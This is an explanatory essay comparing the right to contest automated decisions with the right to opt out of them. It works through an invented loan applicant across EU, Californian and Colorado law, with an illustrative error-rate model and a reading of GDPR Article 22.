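# Contesting AI decisions and opting out of them: two safeguards compared

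## What it means to contest a decision and what it means to avoid it

Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use software to make or prepare consequential decisions, which affect a person's access to things such as credit, work, housing, health care, education or public benefits. Lawmakers have mostly protected the people affected in two ways. Contesting, or appealing, a decision means challenging it after the organisation has made it, to get it changed. Exiting, or opting out, means avoiding automated processing, usually before the decision, so that a person decides instead.

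Contesting a decision and opting out of one are both often called a "right to a human decision". Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that European law had embraced the idea and American law was moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides the proposals into three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. The last form, a categorical exclusion, applies to everyone, whether or not anyone asks for it. The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States as endorsing a right to human decision. They agree less than the list suggests, because the three forms demand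 very different things of the person they protect.

### One loan application

Marta Ruiz, an invented applicant, lives in Madrid, delivers parcels, and asks an online lender for €6,000 to replace her van. Her credit file wrongly includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another Marta Ruiz. She signed a permanent job contract three weeks ago, but her bank statements do not show it yet. No single law gives her all the steps that follow, so the example combines European and US law.

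Californian rules require a business to give people notice before or when it collects their data. According to the National Law Review, the notice must state the purpose of the software, the right to opt out or to appeal to a human reviewer, how the software processes personal data, and the alternative for someone who opts out. The business must also offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a phone number.

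Marta's only safeguard at this point is to opt out. She has to read the notice, estimate how much longer a human decision would take, and choose before she knows what the software would decide. She has never heard of the phone bill and thinks her record is clean, so the software looks quicker and she continues with it. Had she opted out, an underwriter would have opened the same file with the same phone bill in it. Opting out changes who decides but not the data, though an underwriter might have rung her to ask about the bill.

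Whether a loan applicant can opt out depends on where she lives and how the lender works. California's notice and opt-out duties cover only technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*. The European equivalent is a solely automated decision, one that an organisation reaches without meaningful human involvement. If an employee really weighs each score before the lender gives its answer, many of these rights don't apply. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, in the text from the Council of the European Union, gives her no way to opt out beforehand. Its protections apply once the lender has assessed her.

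The software now computes a score, and neither safeguard applies while it does. What can go wrong here determines what Marta could later contest. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate three decisions that are easy to run together:

- The normatively correct decision is the one the lender would make if it could see the future: lend if Marta would in fact repay.
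- The epistemically correct decision is the best one available without seeing the future. It takes the true probability p(x) that someone with Marta's true features x repays, and approves if p(x) is above a threshold τ that the lender has chosen.
- The actual decision uses what the lender has, an estimated model p̂ and recorded features x̃, and approves if p̂(x̃) is above τ.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90. Marta would score 0.94 on her true record, but the stranger's phone bill lowers her score to 0.81, and the lender refuses her.

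When the lender rejects her, the directive requires it to tell her without delay. It must also tell her that it assessed her by automated processing, that she has a right to "human assessment", and how to contest the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view, and request a review. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, points out that the European Commission's proposal included a right to contest the assessment, which the final text replaced with a right to "request a review". The weaker phrase may matter little, since the lender must still explain how to contest the decision.

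The timing matters more to Marta. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), but Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain had not approved its reform by then. For now she may have to rely on the general right to contest a decision in European data protection law.

Suppose Marta appeals. She must know that an appeal exists, meet any deadline the lender sets, and find something wrong with the decision, whereas opting out required her to make a forecast. Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn the decision by the lender's own standards. The lender may hold incorrect data about her, such as the phone bill. It may have neglected evidence that would overrule the score, and her new contract might count. Or there may be other models, as well supported as the one the lender used,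 that would have approved her, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Marta can supply the contract herself, and she can spot the phone bill if somebody shows her the entry. But she can't discover on her own that another model would have approved her, because the lender holds the models and the data needed to test them.

The lender must also have kept records. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) describe contesting as checking later whether the organisation followed the relevant rules in a particular decision. That check needs the inputs the software received, the circumstances at the time, and the version of the software used. If the lender has since retrained its model without keeping the old version, nobody can properly re-examine the 0.81.

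The last step is human review, in which a person with the knowledge and authority to change the automated decision reconsiders it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, asked for roughly this in its opinion on the credit proposal. It said the reviewer should have the ability and authority to change the decision and should evaluate all the pertinent data, including anything the applicant adds. Svetlichnaya notes that the Supervisor gave no criteria for either the ability or the authority. However those terms are interpreted, a junior employee who can see the score but not where the phone bill came from would be a poor reviewer.

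### When an appeal ends as an exit

Marta's reviewer could check whether the software's inputs were right and whether the lender followed its own rules, or could set the score aside and decide the application afresh. If the reviewer decides afresh, Marta no longer has to find an error in the score. Although she contested the decision, she ends up with what opting out would have given her, but later and after a refusal.

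According to Svetlichnaya, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended in 2020 that people who contest a decision should get a hearing, a careful re-examination of their case and the option of a decision that is not automated. It also recommended that the right be affordable to use and that people not be able to waive it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an everyday example, in which a bank refuses a loan through its website and lets the customer phone to have a human reconsider. Whether the call leads to a check or a fresh decision depends on how that person uses the automated score. *The right to human decision* makes the related point that combining human and AI decision-makers blurs the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision.

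Two measures describe how much people benefit from these rights. Uptake is the share of people entitled to use a right who use it. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that change the original decision. If Marta's lender refuses 1,000 people in a month, 50 of them appeal and reviewers change 20 of the decisions, uptake is 5% and the reversal rate is 40%. The 50 who appealed probably had better grounds than the 950 who did not, so these figures don't show that the lender wrongly refused 400 people. Some of the 950 may not have known that they could appeal, however.

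Uptake rates for the two safeguards are not directly comparable, because everyone who applies can opt out, while only people with a decision against them have much reason to appeal. Opting out also has no reversal rate, because there is no first decision to reverse. The lender doesn't find out what the software would have decided about people who opt out unless it scores them anyway.

### Rules that work without being invoked

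Marta had to act to opt out, and she had to act again to appeal. A categorical exclusion would have required no action from her. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, sets a narrow rule of this kind. The software may queue cases for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own." Under that rule, Marta's score of 0.81 would have sent her file to an underwriter, and she would not have needed to know that software had scored her. The rule covers only refusals, so the software could still sort cases, which is presumably where most of the savings lie. The rule's value depends on the human reviewer, and *AllotNet* does not treat human oversight as a guarantee. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans a few practices outright, including certain biometric categorisation systems, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)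 recounts.

A law's wording does not always make clear whether it bans a practice or lets people opt out of it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with serious effects. European regulators read this as a "passive" right, in effect a general ban, while *From digital rights to international human rights*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls it an opt-out rule with exceptions. If the article is a ban, the lender needs a legal exception before it scores Marta, and if it is an opt-out, the lender may score her until she objects.

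### Explanation, correction and audit

People often mistake several related rights for the right to contest an AI decision or the right to opt out of it, but none of those related rights changes a decision by itself.

Explanation is the commonest. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, starts from an applicant much like Marta, whose lender tells her that she has insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the refusal, but she cannot verify the data, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

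- the person gets no reasons;
- she gets reasons but no evidence to test them;
- she has evidence but nowhere to take it;
- there is an appeal, but no standard for deciding it;
- she wins, and the organisation corrects nothing.

A right to have a decision explained does not always come with a right to contest it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but Svetlichnaya notes that the act makes no reference to a right to contest.

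Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, claimants with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and claimants without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart attributes the difference largely to selection, since people bring strong cases and settle them. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the claim. One researcher did all the coding. The cases are reasonable grounds for thinking that challenges without evidence tend to stall, but weak grounds for estimating how many would succeed if everybody had it.

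Counterfactual explanations, a popular form, tell the applicant what change in her data would have produced a different answer, for example that the lender would have approved her with €4,000 more income. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that such advice mainly serves recourse, which aims at a future decision, whereas contest tries to undo a past one. Marta might take on extra shifts, apply again next year and get her van, with the stranger's phone bill still in her file. Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data, and in contest she has to find those errors herself. Freiesleben and his co-authors conclude much the same about standard explanation methods in general. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That looks absurd and suggests that the model errs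 somewhere near her case, but it does not show that the model erred in her case.

Both Huang and Grote and Stewart therefore propose letting people query the system with altered inputs. Marta could remove the phone bill and see the refusal change to an approval, but only if she knew the bill was one of the inputs.

A right to correct data comes closer to solving her problem, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions treats correction and reconsideration as separate rights. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a person can request the personal data that the software used and correct factual errors in them, and after an adverse outcome can also request meaningful human review and reconsideration. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Colorado's AI Landscape*, adds that businesses owe the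 review only where it is commercially reasonable. An applicant could therefore have her data corrected and still be refused.

Audits concern the model as a whole. Huang and Grote place them under justification, the question of whether an organisation should be using the model at all. On that question, the developers and the organisation bear the burden of proof, and experts do the checking. An auditor could correctly find that the lender's model is accurate and fair across thousands of applicants even if the lender was wrong to refuse Marta's application.

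### Why the two safeguards compete

Marta could have both an opt-out before the score and an appeal after it, but both draw on the same staff. Reading the files of applicants who opt out and reviewing the refusals of those who appeal both take training, access to the data and the authority to lend. If the lender employs two underwriters who can each handle 15 files a day, and 25 applicants opt out in a day, the underwriters have time for only five appeals. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the same constraint in systems that pass their uncertain cases to a person, where designers want to pass on as few as possible because human effort is limited. It also observes that regulators seem either to offer people an opt-out or to give them strong safeguards.

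Under some laws, an organisation that offers one safeguard need not offer the other, a design known as substitution. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) treats a request to appeal as a separate type of request. The National Law Review explains that a business need not offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. A lender with 30 places a day has an obvious reason to prefer the appeal, since any applicant might opt out, but only those it refuses are likely to appeal. If it offers only the appeal, the opt-out disappears from Marta's first screen, and she depends on finding out, after the refusal, that someone else's phone bill is in her file.

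## Arguments and a simple model of which safeguard protects more

A lender that drops the opt-out and keeps the appeal gives its underwriters less work. How much its applicants lose depends on how many wrong decisions each safeguard would have prevented, and on whether people have reasons to avoid automated decisions even when the decisions are right.

### The case for contest

The argument for a right to contest starts from due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. Huq describes its core as notice and some kind of hearing. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to contest AI decisions on the same model. They noticed that American proposals for regulating AI dealt mostly with whole systems, and mostly in advance, and they want an individual right as well.

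Kaminski and Urban classify ways of contesting a decision on two scales, one running from precise rules to open standards and the other from procedure to substantive rights. A precise procedural rule might give Marta 30 days to appeal and the lender 30 days to answer, but the lender could follow it and still reject every appeal. A substantive right would also entitle her to win in certain cases, such as when the lender relied on somebody else's debt.

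Appeals also direct human attention to cases where someone has already noticed a problem. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Stewart adds that challenges also help organisations by exposing defects they would otherwise miss. If Marta's appeal shows that the lender's software matches debts by name alone, the lender can fix the matching for other applicants who share a name with a debtor.

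### Exit and voice

Economists' standard terms for leaving and complaining are "exit" and "voice". Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* compared customers or members who leave an organisation with those who try to influence it. He treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless the person felt loyal, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money.

With automated decisions, opting out can easily be more burdensome than appealing, contrary to what that account implies. Everyone who opts out has to wait for an underwriter, including the large majority whom the software would have approved. Only people who were refused go through an appeal, and they already know they have something to gain.

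Opting out also puts less pressure on a company than taking one's business elsewhere. A shopper who leaves takes her money with her, which gives the shop a reason to improve. Marta would still borrow from the same lender after opting out, so the lender would notice little except a longer queue for its underwriters, and it would not learn what was wrong with the software. If the applicants most alert to errors are also the most likely to opt out, the lender loses the most useful complaints.

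Hirschman later discussed situations in which the burden of using voice becomes a benefit. This may happen for people who want a hearing for its own sake, but probably not for an applicant who wants to replace her van.

### The case for opting out

Someone who opts out doesn't have to prove that the AI made an error. That matters most when the applicant can't get the evidence, for example when only the lender could discover that another model would have approved her. An underwriter who never sees the AI's score also can't defer to it. Psychologists call such deference automation bias, although in 2020 Huq found no strong evidence that it occurs with machine learning.

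Opting out also protects people who think it wrong for software to judge them at all, even correctly. An appeal cannot meet that objection, because the software has already judged them by the time they can appeal. Defenders of a right to a human decision often express the objection as a matter of dignity. Germany's Constitutional Court, which Huq cites, held that the state must not treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights, and it struck down a provision that allowed a hijacked plane to be shot down. Credit scoring is very different from that case, so anyone who applies the dignity argument to lending has to explain what the score does to Marta that a tired underwriter with a checklist would not do.

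Control over personal data is another reason to opt out, as long as the opt-out covers the data. If the lender still collects the same records and computes the same score, and only has a person sign the letter, Marta gains no privacy. Even a well-designed opt-out may protect people unevenly. Huq cites research in which people valued their privacy differently depending on whether researchers asked what they would accept to give it up or what they would pay to keep it.

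Medicine has the most developed version of the argument. In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three grounds:

- physicians help patients to form their preferences and values and to act on them;
- AI systems can be biased and opaque;
- patients can have rational concerns about what AI will do to society.

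*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects basing it on patients' rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The objection applies beyond medicine. If people may opt out only for good reasons, they have to argue their case before any decision is made, and opting out loses its main practical advantage over an appeal.

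Ploug and Holm treat refusing and contesting as compatible. Holm (2024) lists effective contestation, a second opinion and "human only" care together, in addition to a basic right to know that AI was involved and how. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, add that the second opinion need not come from a physician, so a patient could challenge one AI system with another, without a human decision. In a later commentary, reported in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and other co-authors ask for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse screening that uses publicly available data without consent. The last right concerns the use of data, so a patient could invoke it without any view on whether the AI is accurate.

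Doctors have a duty of care towards a patient who refuses AI, and a hospital already employs people who can make the diagnosis. An online lender may have neither. Where human attention is scarce, it may go to those who can pay for it. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives the examples of human lawyers for the well-off and human moderation of online posts for a select few. An opt-out that costs money or means waiting several weeks could work the same way. Marta needs the van to earn her living, so she can't easily wait.

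### Whether people do better with a human

Huq doubts that having a person make the decision is valuable enough to support a general right. He argues that people shape nearly all software while designing it, so a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the software has classified someone. Both safeguards lead to a person making the decision, so his doubts apply to appeals as well as opt-outs.

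He starts with accuracy, reading the evidence as showing that machine learning often makes fewer errors than most human decision-makers on tasks both can do. In 2018, for example, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, and without anyone having to prove the tool wrong, the city returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

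Huq is little more persuaded by arguments from dignity and participation. He notes that a 2011 survey found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five different senses, and he thinks the word adds nothing to an argument until someone says which sense is meant. Some senses favour the machine, since people claiming welfare often face stigma and an automated interface might spare them some of it. On participation, he examines the right to a lawyer in criminal cases and concludes that it mainly protects a defendant's choice of who will act for her, rather than her personal involvement. He admits in a footnote that he can't fully answer the view that the law loses its moral claim on citizens who have no part in it.

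Another common complaint is that software judges people by statistics about others. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her belief depends on what the screen was showing and the owner's doesn't. Huq thinks this difference matters for blaming and deterring people, since a penalty that doesn't depend on what someone did gives her no reason to behave. He sees no such problem with predictions. On this distinction, statistical evidence suits a decision to refuse a loan, which rests on a forecast. But accusing a claimant of fraud, or a student of cheating,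 is a claim about what the person did, so the case for having someone look at the individual evidence is much stronger.

Huq also doubts that individual rights can correct an imbalance of power between large organisations and scattered people under pressure. He suspects that individuals are "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" and suggests frequent audits as one alternative. One reply is to let people act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which would spare each member from finding the fault alone.

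Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. This means at least that the software does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards of performance. He would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element, or where there is too little data or nothing sensible to predict. His argument covers only decisions by the state, and he was writing about the predictive tools of 2020. It also concerns how well decisions turn out on average, which is little help to an applicant whose file contains errors.

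In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq. Where AI outperforms people, she wants individuals to have a right to demand it and organisations to have a duty to use it, and in some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot. She criticises Article 22 of the GDPR because lawmakers have created no matching duty to adopt AI, and she cites experiments in which patients were willing to give up better care to have a human decide.

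Her remedy for one-sided debate is to compare machines and people on six points: current performance, ability to serve many people, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. The comparison is fair, and it may sometimes favor people. For example, a fault in automated name-matching recurs in every file it affects, whereas an underwriter's errors are scattered. Few of her examples resemble a loan refusal, and evidence about autopilots is of little use in judging credit scoring. But one example bears directly on rights that people must invoke. She endorses Colleen Chien's proposal to clear eligible criminal records automatically, which moves the burden from the person to the state and so helps the people who would never have applied.

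### A model with illustrative numbers

Which safeguard protects more depends on how often people and software wrongly refuse someone and on how well each safeguard reaches the people it could help. A small model combines these quantities. It covers only eligible people, meaning those the organisation should approve by its own standards.

- E_A is the share of eligible people whom the automated process wrongly refuses, and E_H is the share whom the human process wrongly refuses.
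- x is the share of eligible people who opt out.
- n is the share of wrongly refused people who get usable notice, u is the share of those who then appeal, and r is the share of those appeals that succeed.

Opting out moves a share x of people from error rate E_A to error rate E_H, so it prevents x(E_A − E_H) wrongful refusals per eligible person. Contesting corrects only refusals the software has made, and only those that get through every stage of the process, so it corrects E_A·n·u·r wrongful refusals per eligible person.

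Suppose that 1,000 eligible people apply to a lender, with n = 0.9, u = 0.05, r = 0.5 and x = 0.02, and that the software wrongly refuses 12% of eligible people and human underwriters 6%. These figures are illustrative, and so are the results. The software wrongly refuses 120 people, of whom 108 get usable notice, 5.4 appeal and 2.7 win. If the lender offers an opt-out instead, 20 people use it. The software would have wrongly refused 2.4 of them and the underwriters refuse 1.2, so opting out prevents 1.2 wrongful refusals. Opting out would prevent as many wrongful refusals as appeals reverse if 4.5% of people opted out.

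Now suppose that the software is better than the underwriters, with an error rate of 4% against their 6%. It wrongly refuses 40 people, and contesting the decision rescues 0.9 of them. In this situation, which worries Lobel, opting out does harm because the 20 people who use it swap a 4% risk for a 6% risk, which adds 0.4 wrongful refusals. Under the model's assumptions, an opt-out can leave an eligible person worse off, but an appeal cannot because it begins from a refusal.

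The next table starts from the 12% and 6% case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Wrongful refusals prevented by contest, per 1,000 | Wrongful refusals prevented by opting out, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4.5% of people opt out | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10% of people with notice appeal | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Usable notice reaches only 45% | 1.35 | 1.2 |
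| Underwriters never wrongly refuse anyone | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Software wrongly refuses 4% | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Dividing both formulas by E_A shows that opting out prevents more wrongful refusals than the appeal only if x(1 − E_H/E_A) is larger than n·u·r, which is 2.25% in the starting case. If only 2% of people opt out, the first expression cannot exceed 2%, even with perfect underwriters. The opt-out can then come out ahead only if more people use it or the appeal gets worse. The appeal can get worse quite easily, since a lender that hides the notice or briefs its reviewers badly lowers n·u·r.

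Offering both safeguards prevents about 3.8 wrongful refusals, slightly less than the sum of 2.7 from appeals and 1.2 from opt-outs, because a few people who opt out would otherwise have won an appeal. A lender that drops the opt-out therefore prevents almost 1.2 fewer. Even with both safeguards, more than 116 of the 120 wrongful refusals remain. Improving the software so that it wrongly refuses 11% of people instead of 12% would prevent 10, which supports Huq's preference for a right to a better machine.

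The two safeguards also differ in staff time. When people opt out, underwriters decide 20 files to prevent 1.2 wrongful refusals, or about 17 files for each one prevented. Wrongly refused people bring 5.4 appeals and win 2.7, so reviewers handle two of these appeals for each success, plus any appeals from people the lender rightly refused. Under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, US courts similarly weigh the gain in accuracy from more procedure against the burden of providing it.

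The model leaves out a good deal, and some of it could reverse the ranking.

- It gives no weight to privacy or to the wish not to be judged by software, which are the reasons for opting out that do not depend on error rates.
- It counts a refusal that the lender corrects after three months as equal to one that never happened. If Marta has lost her delivery work by then, it isn't. The wait for an underwriter doesn't count either.
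- It ignores costs to the organisation and to the person, including the fees that a lender might charge for human handling.
- It ignores mistaken reversals and wrongful approvals. Underwriters might have a low E_H simply because they approve nearly everybody, including people who cannot repay.
- It assumes that people who opt out are like everyone else.

The assumption about who opts out probably matters most. Applicants with unusual files, such as recent immigrants with little credit history, may well opt out because they expect trouble from the software. Suppose the software would wrongly refuse 30% of the 20 people who opt out, while underwriters would still wrongly refuse 6%. Opting out then prevents 4.8 wrongful refusals, more than the appeal does. It works best for people who can predict that the software will wrongly refuse them, which Marta could not have done because she knows nothing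 about the phone bill.

The model's r is also harder to observe than it seems, because it covers only appeals by people whom the software wrongly refused, while a published reversal rate covers everyone who appeals. Measured figures for uptake and reversals therefore need careful interpretation before they are used in the formula.

### When opting out looks like a bad sign

A lender may infer something about applicants from their choice to opt out. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would not. Applicants with something to hide from the software have more reason to avoid it, so suppose also that 4% of those who would not repay opt out, compared with 1.5% of those who would. Then eight people who would not repay opt out, along with twelve who would. Only 60% of those who opt out would repay, compared with 80% of all applicants. An underwriter who knows this has a statistical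 reason to be stricter with people who opt out.

Good applicants may then see the danger and stay with the software. If half of the twelve do so, only 6 of the remaining 14 (43%) would repay. As the group gets worse, the underwriter has more reason to be suspicious and good applicants have more reason to leave. This harms people who opted out for reasons unrelated to repayment, such as privacy or a file that software reads badly.

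These numbers are invented too, and the effect depends on underwriters knowing who opted out and caring about it. They may well know, because opt-outs are likely to reach them as a separate pile. If suspicion raised the underwriters' rate of wrongful refusal for this group from 6% to 12%, opting out would have no benefit in the starting case. A lender could reduce the risk by mixing these files with others that its underwriters decide anyway, without marking which applicants opted out. Appeals are less exposed to this problem, because the lender has already refused the person and applicants with good evidence have the most reason to appeal.

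Lawyers use the term adverse inference for a related step in the opposite direction. If a party loses relevant evidence that it should have kept, a court may presume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Stewart invokes this doctrine against organisations that cannot let people test the version of a model that decided their case. Such an organisation has failed to keep something it was responsible for, whereas a person who uses a legal right to opt out has not failed in any duty. Treating her choice as evidence against her is therefore hard to defend, even when the statistics support it.

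### What a challenger needs to know

For an appeal, the values of n, u and r depend heavily on what a person learns after the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, from information that is enough to overturn the decision. They think contestability requires only the first. That seems right for people with no technical training, provided that the reviewer looks for what they could not find.

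Even triggering a review can be difficult. Huang and Grote work through three cases using counterfactual explanations, including that of Kyle Behm, a real job applicant in the US with bipolar disorder who failed personality tests for low-skill service jobs. The explanation that he would have got an interview with a better test score was useful to him only because he could connect the score to his illness and had earlier job reports showing that the illness did not affect his work. An applicant with the same score and explanation but no such reports would have a weaker case.

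In the second case, an AI predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, an invented patient, because he is vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. To contest the prediction, he has to understand the link between diet, iron and fatigue, and why it doesn't hold for him. In the third case, a bank refuses a mortgage to Aisha, also invented, because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The explanation she gets may concern some other feature, so the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which would also have solved Marta's problem quickly.

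Possible discrimination makes it even harder to choose an explanation. Huang and Grote describe an applicant who was denied an interview and would have got one if both her race and her sex had been different, but not if only one had been. She learns this only if somebody tests the combination. With two protected characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with five there are 31, counting one alternative for each characteristic. An organisation that chooses which explanation to give can also choose one that looks harmless, which the literature calls explanation hacking. This is one reason Huang and Grote want applicants to choose the queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

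But neither the applicant nor her case worker can produce evidence about other models. Suppose the lender trains 20 models by the same process as the one it uses, all about equally accurate, and 14 would refuse an applicant while 6 would approve her. This disagreement about one person is called predictive multiplicity. Either the 6 approving models or the 14 refusing models are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the 20 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority. They want lenders to report this share to each applicant, using models drawn at random so that lenders can't choose a set that agrees with their decision.

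An appeal can rely on the proof only to a limited extent. The proof assumes that the recorded data are correct, so Marta would have to remove the phone bill first. The smaller share can never exceed one half, so the guaranteed chance of error never shows that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. That guaranteed chance is also the same whether the lender's model belongs to the 14 or to the 6, although an applicant refused by the minority surely has the better complaint. The mathematics supports treating predictive multiplicity as a reason to have someone examine the file properly, a more modest use than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who count it among the grounds for reversing a decision. Training the extra models also costs money, and each would have to meet the lender's fairness standards.

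A challenger has a stronger case when the data are wrong. If Marta proves that the bill is not hers and the lender's own model scores the corrected record at 0.94, the lender can refuse her only by doubting its model. New evidence, such as her job contract, gives her a case of intermediate strength. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but their theorem assumes that the decision-maker uses the evidence perfectly. The lender's software has no place for the contract, so Marta must persuade a reviewer that it raises her chance of repaying enough, and the result depends on the reviewer.

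Stewart sorts the evidence that helped people win into verification, comparison and testing. Verification means checking the inputs, as Marta needs to do. Comparison means seeing how the system treated others. In a 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could look at results across many applicants, so it could show that hiring software had filtered out those over 55. A single rejected applicant could not have seen the pattern, however much she knew about her own case.

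Testing means changing an input to see how the result changes. Stewart proposes giving people 30 days to ask for access and letting them run up to 50 tests on the model version that decided their case. In his example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 where 0.60 would pass. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This result would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference. It would not reverse the decision by itself, because the year might stand in for something relevant to the job.

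The difference between explanation and evidence also appears in Stewart's collection of legal cases. Among claimants with some access to evidence, 34 of the 36 who had received a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 33 of the 35 who had received none. Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Four cases are very few, and the sample has the selection and single-person coding problems already described, so we can't conclude from these numbers that explanations are useless. But they are consistent with the cases of Aisha and Maria, where the useful thing was to see the record or run the test.

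Access to evidence doesn't help people who have no legal claim. In six of the cases, claimants had examined the algorithms of online platforms closely but still lost because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability for such claims. Testing also has weaknesses. Repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model, so both proposals limit them. Huang and Grote warn that people who are already well off are better placed to use what they learn to game the system. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one. Stewart compares this to cheating in emissions tests and proposes that regulators carry out unannounced checks, using inputs the organisation has not seen.

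## European data protection law: avoidance as the rule, contest as the condition for exceptions

The simple model left out one protection that EU law gives applicants like Marta. Her lender may need a legal reason before it lets software decide about her at all. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, software alone should not, as a rule, make consequential decisions about people. Two of the three exceptions cover organisations that rely on a contract with the person or on her explicit consent, and these organisations may automate the decision only if they let her contest it.

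### The text of Article 22

The first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. Marta's refusal fits the first example.

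An organisation can avoid the article by involving a person in the decision, so regulators have had to decide how much involvement counts. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement had been more than symbolic.

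The second paragraph lists the exceptions. Software alone may decide if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Most lenders would want to use the contract exception, but the Working Party took a narrow view of its requirement that full automation be "necessary". An organisation cannot call full automation necessary if it could reach the same goal by less intrusive means, though the volume of cases may sometimes make human handling impractical. A lender whose two underwriters can read 30 files a day has an argument for necessity if it receives 300 applications a day, but hardly any if it receives 20.

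The exception for explicit consent is in effect an opt-in, because the software may decide only after the person agrees. People who do nothing keep the human decision. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so an organisation that relies on it should have another way of deciding about people who say no. Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to supply the safeguards, as French and German rules on automated administrative acts are meant to do.

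The third paragraph requires an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and it usually can't charge her for it. The fourth paragraph allows automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

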